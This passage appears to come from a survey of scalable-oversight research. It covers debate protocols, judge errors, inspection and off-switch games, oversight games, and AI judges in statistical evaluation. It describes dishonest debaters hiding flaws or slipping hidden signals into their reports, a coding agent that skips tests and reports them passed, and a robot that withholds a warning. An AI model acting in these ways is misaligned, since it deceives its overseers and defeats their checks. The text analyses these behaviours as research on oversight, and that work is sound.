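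They conclude that the judge can trust an argument that is short enough to check, or one whose conclusion is wrong only if many of its steps are wrong. If the conclusion of a 1,024-step argument can be wrong only when at least 100 steps are false, reading about 30 steps at random gives the judge a 95 per cent chance of finding a false one. Iterated amplification has the same difficulty, because a person may split a question into subquestions that the trained system can't answer.

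Doubly-efficient debate avoids the problem because Alice writes out the whole argument, but this means it can't be used to judge arguments far too long for anyone to write down, which was the original hope.

### Probabilities in place of a location

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, changed the rules so that Bob doesn't need to locate the flaw. He becomes an estimator, who only states how likely each part of Alice's argument is to be true. Alice decides which part to examine next. A debate runs as follows:

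1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob gives a probability for "yes". Alice receives a small starting reward to the extent that his probability favours her answer.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into a few subclaims.
3. Bob gives a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims.
4. Software draws one combination from these probabilities and works out whether the claim would then hold. On average, this shows whether Bob's new numbers fit his earlier one. Alice gains in proportion to any mismatch if she named its direction correctly, and loses if she got it wrong.
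5. Alice picks a subclaim, and they repeat steps 2 to 4 for it.
6. At the last level, a person judges the remaining claim, and the payment depends in the same way on how far Bob's probability was from the verdict.

Bob loses whatever Alice gains. The stakes rise with each level, so an honest Alice who exposes an error late in the debate more than recovers her earlier losses.

Suppose Alice uses her argument with 1,024 steps. Bob gives the safety claim a probability of 0 and each final step a probability of 1,023/1,024. These probabilities are consistent because he is sure that exactly one step is false. Alice picks a step and says that his probability for it is too low. She gains 1/1,024 if the step is true and loses 1,023/1,024 if it is false. The gain is 1,023 times as likely as the loss, so her average gain is zero. It is also zero if she says "too high". She can expect to profit only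 if she knows more than Bob about where the flaw is.

For arguments in general, the proof starts with a Bob who gives every combination the same probability. Whenever Alice could tell his probabilities apart from the truth, the proof adjusts them until she no longer can. It needs only a limited number of adjustments, so the final Bob doesn't use much more computing power than Alice. Each adjustment requires the true answers, so nobody can carry out this procedure. The theorem shows that a good Bob exists for any given Alice, but training would still have to find him.

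Bob also has to know roughly what Alice knows. In the discussion of *Prover-Estimator Debate*, a forum post by Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), Irving said the two should be the same model or similar models. A much stronger Alice could find arguments that Bob cannot defend against.

### Which arguments are stable?

A dishonest Bob can spread a large error over many small ones. Suppose a true claim needs all three of its subclaims to be true. Bob says the claim has a 30 per cent chance of being false, and gives each subclaim a 10 per cent chance of being the false one. These numbers are consistent, but the largest error Alice can expose is now 10 points. If any two of the three subclaims were enough, the claim would be false only when at least two subclaims were false. To reach 30 per cent for the claim, Bob would then have to give each subclaim at least a 20 per cent chance of being false.

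The ρ-stability condition limits how far Bob can shrink his error in this way. A split is ρ-stable if the verdict on the main claim is wrong with probability at most ρε whenever each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε. The table compares the two rules for an argument with six levels and 729 final steps.

| Subclaims needed | ρ | Bob's 30-point error after six levels | Debates before a useful training signal, ignoring constants |
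|---|---|---|---|
| all three | 3 | 0.04 points | 729 |
| any two of three | 1.5 | 2.6 points | 11 |

Each debate ends with one human judgement. If each judgement takes a minute, the first rule requires 12 hours of judging and the second requires 11 minutes. If every step must hold, people must make as many judgements as the argument has steps, so debate saves them no work.

Conclusions that rest on a lot of evidence tend to be stable. Suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. To overturn the majority, Bob has to cast doubt on a quarter of the favourable studies, so ρ is 4 however many studies there are. But the theorem's limit on Bob's computation includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims in one split. That factor is 512 for three subclaims and about a billion for ten, so Alice would have to divide a large set of studies into small groups.

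In July 2026, a revision of the paper corrected an error in its main theorem caused by an earlier definition of stability. The three researchers who found and fixed the error joined as authors.

If Alice knows only unstable arguments for a true answer, the protocol rejects the answer, so instability leads to missed answers but does not reward false ones. The loss could still be large. In the discussion of Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Barnes wrote that the stability condition excludes any argument in which errors accumulate, such as a mathematical proof, and that the protocol doesn't solve the original examples. Errors also accumulate in an argument that none of 1,024 files contains a security hole. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that provers could give machine-checkable proofs for mathematical subclaims and debate the rest.

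Brown-Cohen and Irving hope to make other arguments stable by adding independent evidence. Suppose nine tests of a program are each wrong 10 per cent of the time. The majority is wrong 0.09 per cent of the time if their errors are independent, but 10 per cent of the time if all nine share one blind spot. As the forum post *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate’s stability construction* points out, checking the tests one at a time won't distinguish these cases, because each test has the same error rate in both.

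Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained a prover and an estimator on questions about long texts, with stronger models in place of the human judge. They report that training did not produce truthful reasoning, and that the models instead exploited the estimator's weaknesses or settled into uninformative exchanges. The prover and estimator each had only about a billion parameters, and the estimator was trained on labelled subclaims instead of the theorem's rewards. This is therefore weak evidence against the protocol, but it shows that training may not find the good strategies that the theorem proves exist.

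### Conclusions without a readable argument

All these protocols rely on an argument whose steps people could judge. Barnes and Christiano distinguish knowledge gained by reasoning step by step from knowledge gained by seeing many examples. An engineer who has reviewed thousands of programs may be right 90 per cent of the time when she predicts that one will fail, yet be unable to break her impression into steps that a newcomer could check.

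A trained model may have much more knowledge of this kind. Suppose it has learned from ten million programs which ones tend to fail. A person who spent a minute on each would need 19 years to see the same examples, and might still not notice the pattern. The model could write an argument for its prediction afterwards, but if that argument doesn't follow how it made the prediction, the model and its opponent may both be unable to find a mistake in the argument.

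This matters most when a model expects a plan to have consequences that people would not want. Barnes and Christiano want oversight to bring out everything a model knows, so that its supervisor can foresee these consequences too. For knowledge learned from examples, they suggest looking for ways to trust a model's generalisations instead of trying to verify each conclusion by debate. In their work on doubly-efficient debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether an honest prover can have an efficient strategy when no argument of feasible length exists.

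### When the judge is wrong

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* lists good human input as one requirement for debate, separate from a solution to obfuscated arguments. A verdict that rests on a single judgement is only as reliable as that judgement. If people misjudge 1 per cent of all steps and the judge checks one step at random, the check will be wrong 1 per cent of the time, regardless of the argument's length.

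But in a debate, a prover picks the step that people judge. If Alice argues honestly from 1,000 true steps, people will wrongly reject about ten of them. If Bob can predict which ones, he disputes one and wins. The table shows the chance that he has at least one such step.

| True steps in Alice's argument | Chance that people would reject at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 100 | 63% |
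| 1,000 | 99.996% |

Alice can protect herself from human judges' mistakes by predicting their verdicts, as in doubly-efficient debate, but then those mistakes become part of the conclusion. A dishonest Alice can also exploit the mistakes by choosing a single false step that people will accept.

Asking more people helps only if they make different mistakes. If 70 per cent of people share a misconception about a step, a majority vote of nine people is wrong 90 per cent of the time, which is worse than asking one person. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether debate can work when people are wrong about a limited set of questions, chosen either at random or in the worst possible way. Even random errors, which the table assumes, are enough to defeat a long argument in which every step must hold if the provers can predict those errors.

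Prover-estimator debate has a similar weakness. A commenter on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post imagined judges who find unpleasant claims improbable. Alice could phrase her subclaims so that the judges' answers contradict each other, and Bob would lose points whether he predicted those answers or kept his own estimates consistent. Irving replied that debate speeds up a long process of human judgement. If the full process would give a wrong result, speeding it up will not correct the error, though some protocols may tolerate certain kinds of systematic error.

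Reliable judges also cost more. Barnes and Christiano first hired online workers, who judged poorly, partly because they were not paying attention. The researchers then accepted only people who answered all five questions on a reasoning test correctly.

### A correct verdict with a side effect

A debate can end with the right verdict and still influence the judge in other ways. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) distinguishes a prover's task objective (here, winning the debate) from its latent objective (anything else it pursues through its messages). If several arguments would win, the prover can pick the one that best serves the latent objective. For example, a prover that has to show a bridge is unsafe can choose evidence that also suggests neglected maintenance, although nobody asked about the cause.

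The mathematical model uses doubly-efficient debate with varying human judgements. Alice reports a probability for each step, and a random draw then decides the step. She wants to reveal one hidden yes-or-no fact, so she raises each report by a small amount Δ if the fact is true and lowers it by Δ otherwise.

Let K again be the sensitivity of the final result to the individual probabilities. For K = 1, shifts of less than 1/2,400, or about 0.04 percentage points, hardly change Alice's chance of winning. Over T steps, however, shifts of size Δ add up to ΔT, while the random variation in the draws grows only with the square root of T, so the direction of the shift becomes visible after enough steps. Holland and his co-authors prove that the debate reveals at least a share of order Δ²T of the missing information about the fact, until it has revealed nearly all of it.

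At the largest safe shift, Δ²T reaches 1 only after 5.76 million steps, so a debate of 1,000 steps need not reveal much. But the shift has to be this small only because the judge uses 20 million human judgements per dispute to check disputed reports precisely. A judge that let shifts of five percentage points pass would need far fewer judgements, but Δ²T would then reach 1 after 400 steps, making it easier for Alice to pass on information.

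The proposed remedy also lets Bob object when Alice's last W reports are, on average, too high or too low. An honest Alice still wins with probability at least 3/5, while one who keeps shifting her reports by 1/(150√W) or more wins with probability at most 1/150. Catching a shift of 1/2,400 requires a W of 256. If the judge needs as many human judgements for each of these reports as for one disputed report, the check takes 256 times as much human work, while the provers' work per step stays the same.

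Holland and colleagues claim only that this limits the strategy they studied. A prover who raised every other report and lowered the rest could still send a signal while keeping the average near zero. They measure what a reader could in principle infer from the record, which may be much more than a judge would notice or believe. They have not tested the model on people. Theoretical results also show limits on what a filter can catch if it has far less computing power than the model it screens.

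### When checking stays cheaper than doing

A judge can do less work than the provers if people can follow the argument step by step and correctly judge the steps that the provers choose to dispute. This is stricter than being right about most steps. The conclusion must also hold despite isolated mistakes, or an opponent must be able and willing to find those mistakes.

In her comments on the new protocol, Barnes hoped for a way to tell whether the debaters could find a flaw if one existed. A judge could then draw conclusions from Bob's silence. Suppose an argument has a 50 per cent chance of containing a flaw, and Bob raises no objection. If he normally finds 95 per cent of such flaws, the chance drops to about 5 per cent, and the judge has learned a lot without reading any of the argument. If he normally finds 5 per cent, it drops only to 49 per cent. Somebody could estimate Bob's success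 rate by planting errors in similar arguments, but the estimate would be too high if Alice can hide her errors better than the planted ones were hidden.

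## When is a human check worth its cost?

A reviewer who can't judge every output has to choose which ones to judge. Nayebi's term T measures the cost of a round of judgements but not their value. The cost and value of a single check are easy to compare.

Suppose 2 per cent of the programs that an AI system writes contain a serious fault. A reviewer notices 80 per cent of these faults, a fault that gets past her costs $10,000, and a review costs $100. On average, a review prevents a loss of 0.02 × 0.8 × $10,000 = $160, so it is worth $60 more than it costs. In general, a check pays if

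pdL > c,

where p is the probability of a fault, d the probability that the check finds it, L the loss averted and c the price of the check. With the other figures unchanged, reviews stop paying once fewer than 1.25 per cent of programs are faulty, or if the reviewer finds fewer than half of the faults. False alarms also count against a check. If she wrongly rejects 5 per cent of the sound programs, and each rejection costs $1,000 in delays, she loses $49 per review and the gain shrinks to $11.

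An average fault rate can hide large differences between programs. Suppose that among 1,000 programs, software can pick out 100 with a fault rate of 11 per cent, leaving 900 with a rate of 1 per cent. Reviewing all 1,000 brings a net gain of $60,000, but reviewing only the 100 brings $78,000, because each review of a low-risk program costs $20 more than it saves. If the reviewer has time for only 50 programs, the cost of each review is $100 plus what she would have saved by reviewing another program instead.

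### When the checked party responds

So far the fault rate has been a fixed number, but a party that knows about the checks may adapt to them. For example, a coding agent that is supposed to test every program could skip the tests and report that they passed. If its training rewards finished work, it gains from this unless somebody notices. This situation can be modeled as an inspection game, in which the inspector decides whether to check at the same time as the agent decides whether to cheat.

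Let g be what the agent gains by cheating unnoticed and P what it loses if the inspector catches it. Assume for now that a check always reveals cheating and that c is less than L. Each cell shows the inspector's payoff first and the agent's second.

| | Agent is honest | Agent cheats |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector checks | −c, 0 | −c, −P |
| Inspector does not check | 0, 0 | −L, g |

If the inspector always checks, the agent never cheats and her checks are wasted. But if she never checks, the agent always cheats, so checking would be worthwhile. The only equilibrium is therefore for both to choose at random, which each will do only if its two options are equally good.

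Suppose the agent cheats with probability x, and the inspector loses L if it cheats unchecked. Without a check, she loses xL on average. A check costs her c, so the two options are equal for her when x = c/L. Now suppose she checks with probability y. An agent that cheats gains g if unchecked and loses P if checked, so it gets (1 − y)g − yP on average. An honest agent gets 0, so cheating and honesty are equal for the agent when y = g/(g + P).

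The price of a check affects only the agent's probability, while the agent's gains and losses affect only the inspector's probability. The table uses L = $10,000 and g = 1.

| | Agent cheats | Inspector checks |
|---|---|---|
| c = $100, P = 4 | 1% | 20% |
| c = $50, P = 4 | 0.5% | 20% |
| c = $100, P = 9 | 1% | 10% |

Halving the cost of a check halves the cheating, but the inspector checks as often as before. The lower cost gives her a reason to check more, but the agent responds by cheating less, which removes that reason. A harsher penalty halves the number of checks and leaves the amount of cheating unchanged.

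If a check finds only 80 per cent of cheating, the inspector has to check 25 per cent of the work instead of 20, and the agent cheats 1.25 per cent of the time, the break-even rate from the first example. If a check finds less than 20 per cent, the agent gains by cheating even if the inspector checks everything.

In the first row of the table, the inspector loses an average of $100 per program, $20 on checks and $80 on undetected cheating. She could do much better by announcing in advance that she will check 21 per cent of all programs. If the agent believes her, it has no reason to cheat, and she spends an average of $21 per program. But she then never finds any cheating, and will be tempted to stop checking. She can avoid the temptation by letting software draw the sample.

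### Contracts that verify only some reports

In *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (1979), the economist Robert Townsend studied contracts in which one party sees how a venture turned out and the other can find out only by paying for verification. The parties commit in advance to which reports will trigger verification.

Suppose a farmer borrows money. Only she knows the size of her harvest, but the lender can inspect her barn for $10. All reports that the lender doesn't verify must lead to the same repayment, or she would always make the one with the lowest repayment. So they agree on a repayment of $100. If she pays it, the lender doesn't inspect. If she says the harvest was worth less than that, the lender inspects the barn and takes what is there. If this happens one year in ten, inspections cost $1 a year on average, instead of $10 if the lender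 inspected every year. The contract is an ordinary loan, with inspection in place of bankruptcy proceedings. Townsend also considered verifying reports at random, which can be cheaper still.

Checking only the reports that an AI system could gain from making saves a lot of work when those reports are rare. A system rewarded for released programs could gain from reporting that a program is safe, but not from reporting a fault, so its reviewer can accept reports of faults without checking them. But if the system reports 90 per cent of programs as safe, this spares her only a tenth of the work, and she still needs random checks for the rest.

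### What a helpful robot should ask

An inspector has to worry about cheating because the agent has aims of its own. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) considers a robot with no aims of its own. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning is a game in which a human and a robot receive the same reward, which depends on the state of the world, both players' actions and a parameter θ that describes what the human wants. Only the human knows θ. The robot starts with a probability distribution over possible values of θ and learns more by watching what the human does.

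In one of the paper's examples, θ is the value of a paperclip and 1 − θ the value of a staple. The human first makes two items, and the robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. Suppose all values of θ between 0 and 1 are equally likely and the true value is 0.49. If the human thinks only of her own output, she makes two staples, as she would for any θ below a half. The robot then estimates θ at about 0.25 and makes 90 staples, worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each instead, she gives up 0.02 but can show the robot that she values the two almost equally. It then makes 50 of each, worth 50 to her.

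The human is therefore better off teaching the robot than working as efficiently as she can. But the calculation leaves out the effort of teaching, which requires her to think about how the robot will interpret her choice. If that effort reduces the reward by more than 4.08, she should make two staples instead. A designer could include a penalty for this effort, because the reward can depend on the human's action, but the definition doesn't require one and the example has none.

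Later work has reduced the computation the machine needs to solve the game. A joint plan must specify what the human does for every possible θ, so with three actions and ten values of θ, there are 59,049 possible plans for her first move alone. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, removed this exponential growth by using the fact that the human already knows everything relevant. Their method also drops the assumption that she is perfectly rational, but it does not save her time.

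In *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), a robot is considering an action, and only the human knows its value to her, U. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or tell her its plan and wait for her to let it proceed or switch it off. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the robot's uncertainty about U as a draw by Nature at the start of the game.

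Suppose the robot estimates that an action is worth 10 with probability 0.7 and −20 with probability 0.3. Acting at once is worth 7 − 6 = 1 on average, and switching off is worth 0. A rational human allows the action only when it is good, so waiting for the human is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7 on average. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that with a rational human, waiting is never worse than acting at once or switching off, and is strictly better whenever the robot assigns some probability to the action's value being positive and some to it being negative. The robot then has no reason to disable its off switch.

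This result assumes that asking places no burden on the human. The advantage of waiting is 6 here, so a robot that maximizes her total payoff will act without asking if the time and attention a question takes would lower that payoff by more than 6. This is the threshold from the start of the section with perfect detection, because 6 is the probability of harm times its size, 0.3 × 20. If the robot puts the probability of harm at 1 per cent, the advantage falls to 0.2, and even a small burden outweighs it. If that estimate is too low, the robot will skip questions that would have corrected it.

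The human can also make mistakes. In the paper's example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch. Suppose the human in the example with U decides wrongly with probability e. Waiting is worth 7 − 13e, which is better than acting if e is below 46 per cent. If each question costs 3, waiting is better only if e is below 23 per cent. The more the human's attention costs, the more accurate she has to be for the robot to consult her.

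### The Oversight Game

*The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) adds a penalty for using the human's attention and lets the interaction run over many steps. At each step, a finished AI system proposes an action. A control layer then chooses between "play", which carries out the action, and "ask", while the human simultaneously chooses between "trust" and "oversee". The human can replace the action or shut the system down only if the control layer asks and she oversees. She can't intervene if it plays, so the model is of no use against a system that tries to avoid scrutiny. It is meant for cooperative systems whose human overseers trust them too much or can't keep up with their decisions.

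In the main version, both players get the same reward. It drops by a large amount for every unsafe action, and by smaller amounts each time the AI asks and each time the human oversees.

The central theorem shows that more autonomy for the AI can't harm the human if two conditions hold. First, there must be a single function, called the potential, that changes by exactly as much as a player's expected total reward whenever either player changes its own policy. Second, the part of the human's reward that the potential doesn't capture must not fall when the AI stops asking. A trainee who learns from every question would violate the second condition.

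Suppose the AI switches from "ask" to "play" in one state and this increases its own expected reward. The potential rises by the same amount. The human's expected reward changes by that amount plus a remainder, which is not negative under the second condition, so she can't be worse off.

If both players have the same reward, both conditions hold automatically, but the theorem then adds little, since whatever is good for one is good for the other. Overman and Bayati also cover rewards that differ by a private part of at most κ per step. The human can then lose at most 4κ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor, the weight of the next step's reward relative to the present one. In their example with different rewards, κ is 0.5. With γ = 0.99, the value they use to train the underlying system, the limit is 200, four times the penalty of 50 for an unsafe action, so the guarantee is loose.

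A second theorem is that, among all pairs of policies that never lead to an unsafe action, the pair with the lowest cost of asking and overseeing is stable, meaning neither player can lower the cost further without giving up safety. This assumes that a safe pair exists and that the designer can list the unsafe actions in every state.

In the first experiment, a simulated robot had learned to cross a grid before the researchers put lava on its route. The simulated human could recognise lava but didn't know the way, so its only correction was to replace a dangerous move with a random safe one. Asking and overseeing each carried a penalty of 0.1. The robot and the simulated human learned separately, and within 2,500 rounds of training they no longer entered the lava. The share of steps at which they asked or oversaw fell from about 50 per cent to 28.

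The second experiment used 144 scenarios in which an AI assistant operates tools such as email or payment services. One language model played the assistant's control layer and another played the human. Asking and overseeing cost 3 each, so a supervised step cost 6.

| Experiment | AI asks | "Human" oversees |
|---|---|---|
| Lava, equal prices | 28% | 28% |
| Lava, overseeing ten times as expensive as asking | about 40% | about 32% |
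| Tools, risky steps | 99.4% | 99.8% |
| Tools, safe steps | 3.9% | 2.7% |

One scenario shows the benefit of asking selectively. A user wants the assistant to open a smart lock for everyone invited to a party. If it doesn't ask, it has an 80 per cent chance of misreading the guest list and a 75 per cent chance of granting access for too long, and each mistake carries a penalty of 40. The expected loss is 32 for the first decision and 30 for the second, compared with 6 for a supervised step. In total, never asking yields −32 and always asking yields −18. The paper reports about +21 for asking only at the two risky steps. Calculating from its own figures gives between 10 and 13, which is still the best result.

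These were easy decisions. In the risky steps, acting alone had a 70 to 95 per cent chance of causing a loss of at least 18, so the expected loss was at least twice the cost of oversight. In the safe steps, nothing could go wrong. The experiment shows that two models can learn to tell such cases apart, but not how they would do when the expected loss is close to the cost of oversight. Their instructions told them to ask or oversee when an action was risky, and they already did so about 85 per cent of the time before training. The clearest improvement was in safe steps, where they had intervened 40 to 50 per cent of the time before training.

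The lava experiment with unequal costs is harder to interpret. At least a fifth of the AI's questions went unanswered, so they incurred a cost but had no effect. The human oversaw slightly more often than in the first run, even though overseeing cost five times as much. Other training settings had also changed, so we can't tell from this comparison how she responds to the cost.

### A warning that nobody heeds

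Neither side has private information in the Oversight Game, but both do in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, July 2026). Only the human knows how much she values each outcome, and only the AI knows how good its proposal is. A contextual bandit is a series of decisions in which each new situation is independent of earlier actions. This independence makes the one-round game simple enough to solve exactly.

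In Tong's example, a warehouse robot proposes to take an item quickly from a high shelf. This is worth 430 to the operator if the shelf is sound and −840 if a bracket is broken, because the stack will probably fall. The robot's sensors show that the bracket is broken, but the operator can't see this and gives it a 30 per cent probability. A question costs 100 and overseeing costs nothing.

By her estimate, the action is worth 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49, so she would let it go ahead. If being asked would not change her decision, the robot has no reason to spend 100 on asking. It doesn't ask, and the stack falls. She would step in only if she put the probability of a broken bracket above 34 per cent.

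The two could instead agree that the robot asks only when it has found a hazard. The operator then learns from the robot's question that the bracket is broken, and she stops the robot. Her earlier estimate of 30 per cent no longer matters. The robot gives a 50 per cent chance that she minds a falling stack, and asking is worthwhile as long as this chance is above 100/840, or 12 per cent. Compared with never asking, the agreement gains 0.3 × (0.5 × 840 − 100) = 96 per round on average.

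Tong calls the region between the two rules a "slab" of avoidable harm. Its size depends on the cost of overseeing, and the higher that cost, the more the operator and the robot gain from agreeing on what a question means. If overseeing costs 200 instead of nothing, an operator who ignores the meaning of questions steps in only when she thinks a broken bracket is about 50 per cent likely. Under the agreement, the robot's threshold rises only from 12 to 16 per cent.

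The agreement works only if the robot refrains from asking when the shelf is sound. If it asks every time, its questions carry no information and the operator is back at 30 per cent. An AI system that asks too often wastes her time and makes its real warnings useless.

Over several rounds, the operator may learn even without an agreement. In the example, a broken bracket leads to a fallen stack or a dropped item 90 per cent of the time, and neither ever happens with a sound shelf, so she knows after the first accident that the bracket is broken. By then she has lost 700 or 1,000. The robot can also ask a question that it expects her to ignore at first, so that she takes it into account in the next round. This is better than never asking if the chance that she cares is above a threshold slightly higher than the earlier one, about 13 per cent when the next round counts for 90 per cent as much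 as the present one. Tong leaves open which policy is best over many rounds, and both players have the same goals throughout. A robot that gained from finishing the job would have a reason to withhold the warning.

### When everyone skips the check

The threshold also depends on who bears the loss. In the first example, a review costs $100 and saves $160. Suppose the $100 is the value of the reviewer's own time, but she bears only a tenth of any loss and her colleagues and customers bear the rest. Then the review saves her only $16, so she skips it.

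*The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (Hila, 2026) models what happens when many people choose whether to check an AI system's output. A user can, for example, accept the output by default, audit it before use, or audit it only when the stakes are high. Users switch between such strategies as their trust, the errors they notice and the effort of checking change. Those who mainly want to produce a lot tend to end up accepting everything, because fluent output gives them few signs of error. Accepting everything also undermines the threshold rule, because users who stop checking no longer learn the fault rate.

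Between two users, the choice can be a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if they cooperated. Suppose verifying a report costs its author 3 and is worth 2 to each of the two people who rely on it. These are the author's payoffs:

| | Colleague verifies | Colleague doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Author verifies | 1 | −1 |
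| Author doesn't | 2 | 0 |

Each of the two authors gains 1 by skipping verification, but if both skip it, both end up with 0 instead of 1. If ten people relied on every report, verification would be worth 20 in total, but the report's author would still lose more than she gained by doing it.

Hila describes three ways individual choices can combine. If people choose without communicating, most may end up delegating, because those who still verify fall behind. If they see and discuss what others do, local norms can develop for or against verifying, and a minority of careful users may keep verifying. Institutions can also change the payoffs with audits, penalties and rules on disclosing where a result came from.

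The paper gives a formula for how delegation becomes locked in. The benefit of delegating is the quality of the output divided by the effort it takes, plus a bonus that grows with the number of other people who delegate. Suppose careful work has a quality of 0.98 and takes 2 hours, a ratio of 0.49, while delegated work has a quality of 0.9 and takes half an hour, a ratio of 1.8. If errors spread and the quality of delegated work falls to 0.5, its ratio is still 1.0, so nobody goes back to careful work even without the bonus. This result depends heavily on dividing by effort, which makes almost any output look attractive if it takes hardly any time. If a bad report costs $10,000, subtracting the expected loss would be more sensible and could reverse the result. The model is conceptual, and Hila does not test it on data.

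An employer can treat skipped reviews as an inspection game. A reviewer who skips one saves $100 and bears $16 of the expected loss, so she gains $84. If getting caught costs her $800, the employer needs to audit about 84/884 of her reviews, or slightly fewer than one in ten, to deter her from skipping them. An audit that only checks whether she did the review may cost much less than redoing it.

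## How far can cheap AI judgements replace expensive human ones?

Spot checks leave most outputs unjudged. An AI judge can score all of them cheaply, but nobody knows in advance how often it is wrong. Prediction-powered inference is a statistical method in which an AI judge scores many outputs and people score a small random sample of them. Comparing the two sets of scores on that sample shows how far off the AI scores are.

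Suppose a developer wants to know what share of an AI system's programs a human reviewer would pass. An AI judge passes 62 per cent of 1,000 programs. The judge and human reviewers both assess another 98 programs, and the humans' pass rate is 4 percentage points lower than the judge's. The estimate is therefore 62 − 4 = 58 per cent. If the judge is too lenient, its leniency raises both the 62 and the 4 by the same amount on average, so it cancels out.

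*Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) compares this method with the shortcut of treating AI predictions as real observations. In every application in the paper, the shortcut gave a confidence interval that missed the true value.

### Splitting a budget

If people and the AI judge both score n outputs, and the judge alone scores m more, the variance of the estimate is

A/m + G/n,

where A is the variance of the AI scores and G the variance of the gap between the human and AI scores.

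Suppose a human label (one recorded verdict) costs $10, an AI label costs one cent, and the developer has $1,000. Half of the programs would pass a human review. The judge agrees with people 90 per cent of the time and wrongly passes as many programs as it wrongly fails. A score that is equally likely to be 0 or 1 has a variance of 0.25, so A = 0.25. The gap is 0 for 90 per cent of the programs, +1 for 5 per cent and −1 for 5 per cent, so G = 0.1.

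| Human labels | Additional AI labels | Variance | Relative to people alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 0.00250 | 100% |
| 98 | 1,000 | 0.00127 | 51% |
| 95 | 4,800 | 0.00110 | 44% |
| 50 | 49,900 | 0.00201 | 80% |

If the developer trades two human labels for 1,000 AI labels, the estimate is as precise as one from 197 human labels. Trading away half of the human labels loses most of this gain, because the correction then relies on too few human labels.

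At the best split, an extra dollar reduces the variance equally whichever kind of label it buys. Let cₕ and cₐ be the prices of a human and an AI label. A dollar buys 1/cₐ AI labels, which lower the variance by about A/(m²cₐ), or 1/cₕ human labels, which lower it by about G/(n²cₕ). Setting these equal gives

m/n = √(A/G) · √(cₕ/cₐ).

In the example, this is 1.58 × 31.6, or 50 AI labels for every human one. Because of the square root, making the AI judge a hundred times cheaper calls for only ten times as many AI labels per human label. *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2025) derives a similar rule for a slightly more efficient version of the method.

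Making the AI labels free would only lower the variance from 44 to 40 per cent of its original value. To reduce it further, the developer would need more human labels or a better judge. If each AI label cost $1, the best split between human and AI labels would leave 96 per cent of the variance, so the judge would hardly be worth using.

Adding more AI labels can also make an estimate worse, according to *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), which points out that the quality of AI predictions is rarely the same for all kinds of cases. Researchers who count AI labels as human ones will plan studies that are too small. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives formulas for the number of human labels a study needs alongside a given number of AI labels.

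### When the judge is no better than the model

The saving also depends on the system being judged. Suppose its programs improve until 90 per cent would pass, while the judge still agrees with people 90 per cent of the time, with balanced errors. The human scores now have a variance of only 0.09, but the gap between the human and AI scores still has a variance of 0.1, so the developer would get a more precise estimate from the human scores alone.

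The remedy is to multiply every AI score by a weight λ, both in the average and in the gap, and to choose the λ that minimises the variance. With plenty of AI labels, this saves a share of human labels about equal to the square of the correlation between human and AI scores. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) uses this share to compare automatic measures of translation quality. Because the correlation is squared, even a measure whose scores tend to fall as human scores rise can save human work.

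The table applies the rule to a judge with 90 per cent agreement and balanced errors.

| Programs that would pass | Squared correlation | Human labels that do the work of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.64 | 36 |
| 80% | 0.47 | 53 |
| 90% | 0.20 | 80 |
| 95% | 0.003 | nearly 100 |

In the last row, 5 per cent of all programs are faulty, and the judge passes every one of them.

In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved that, for pass-or-fail scores, no unbiased method has a lower variance than prediction-powered inference with the best weight. They also proved that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, the squared correlation between its scores and the human scores is at most 0.5. Using the judge therefore reduces the number of human labels needed by at most half, however many AI labels the developer buys.

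Here "no more accurate" means that the judge agrees with the true verdict at least 50 per cent of the time, but no more often than the model succeeds at its task. This comparison makes sense only if judging is about as hard as doing the task. The theorem also assumes that people label a random sample and that the calculation uses only the scores, not the content of the outputs.

The limit arises because a judge that errs as often as the model fails can't cleanly separate the model's failures from its own mistakes. Suppose that 10 of 100 programs are faulty and the judge makes 10 mistakes. In the best case for the developer, all 10 mistakes are false alarms, so the judge flags 20 programs, half of which are sound. The squared correlation is then 0.44, which means that 56 human labels combined with the judge's verdicts give as precise an estimate as 100 human labels alone. As faults and mistakes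 both become rarer while staying equal in number, the number of human labels needed approaches 50.

The limit matters most when developers evaluate a new model that may be better than every available judge. Without human labels, a judge that is less accurate than the models it scores can even rank them in the wrong order. Suppose the judge answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly. Model A gets the same 80 right and 5 more, and model B gets the same 80 right and 15 more. The judge marks every answer that differs from its own as wrong, so it gives A 95 points and B 85, when the true scores are 85 and 95. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found bias in real judges too, which overrated models less accurate than themselves and underrated more accurate ones.

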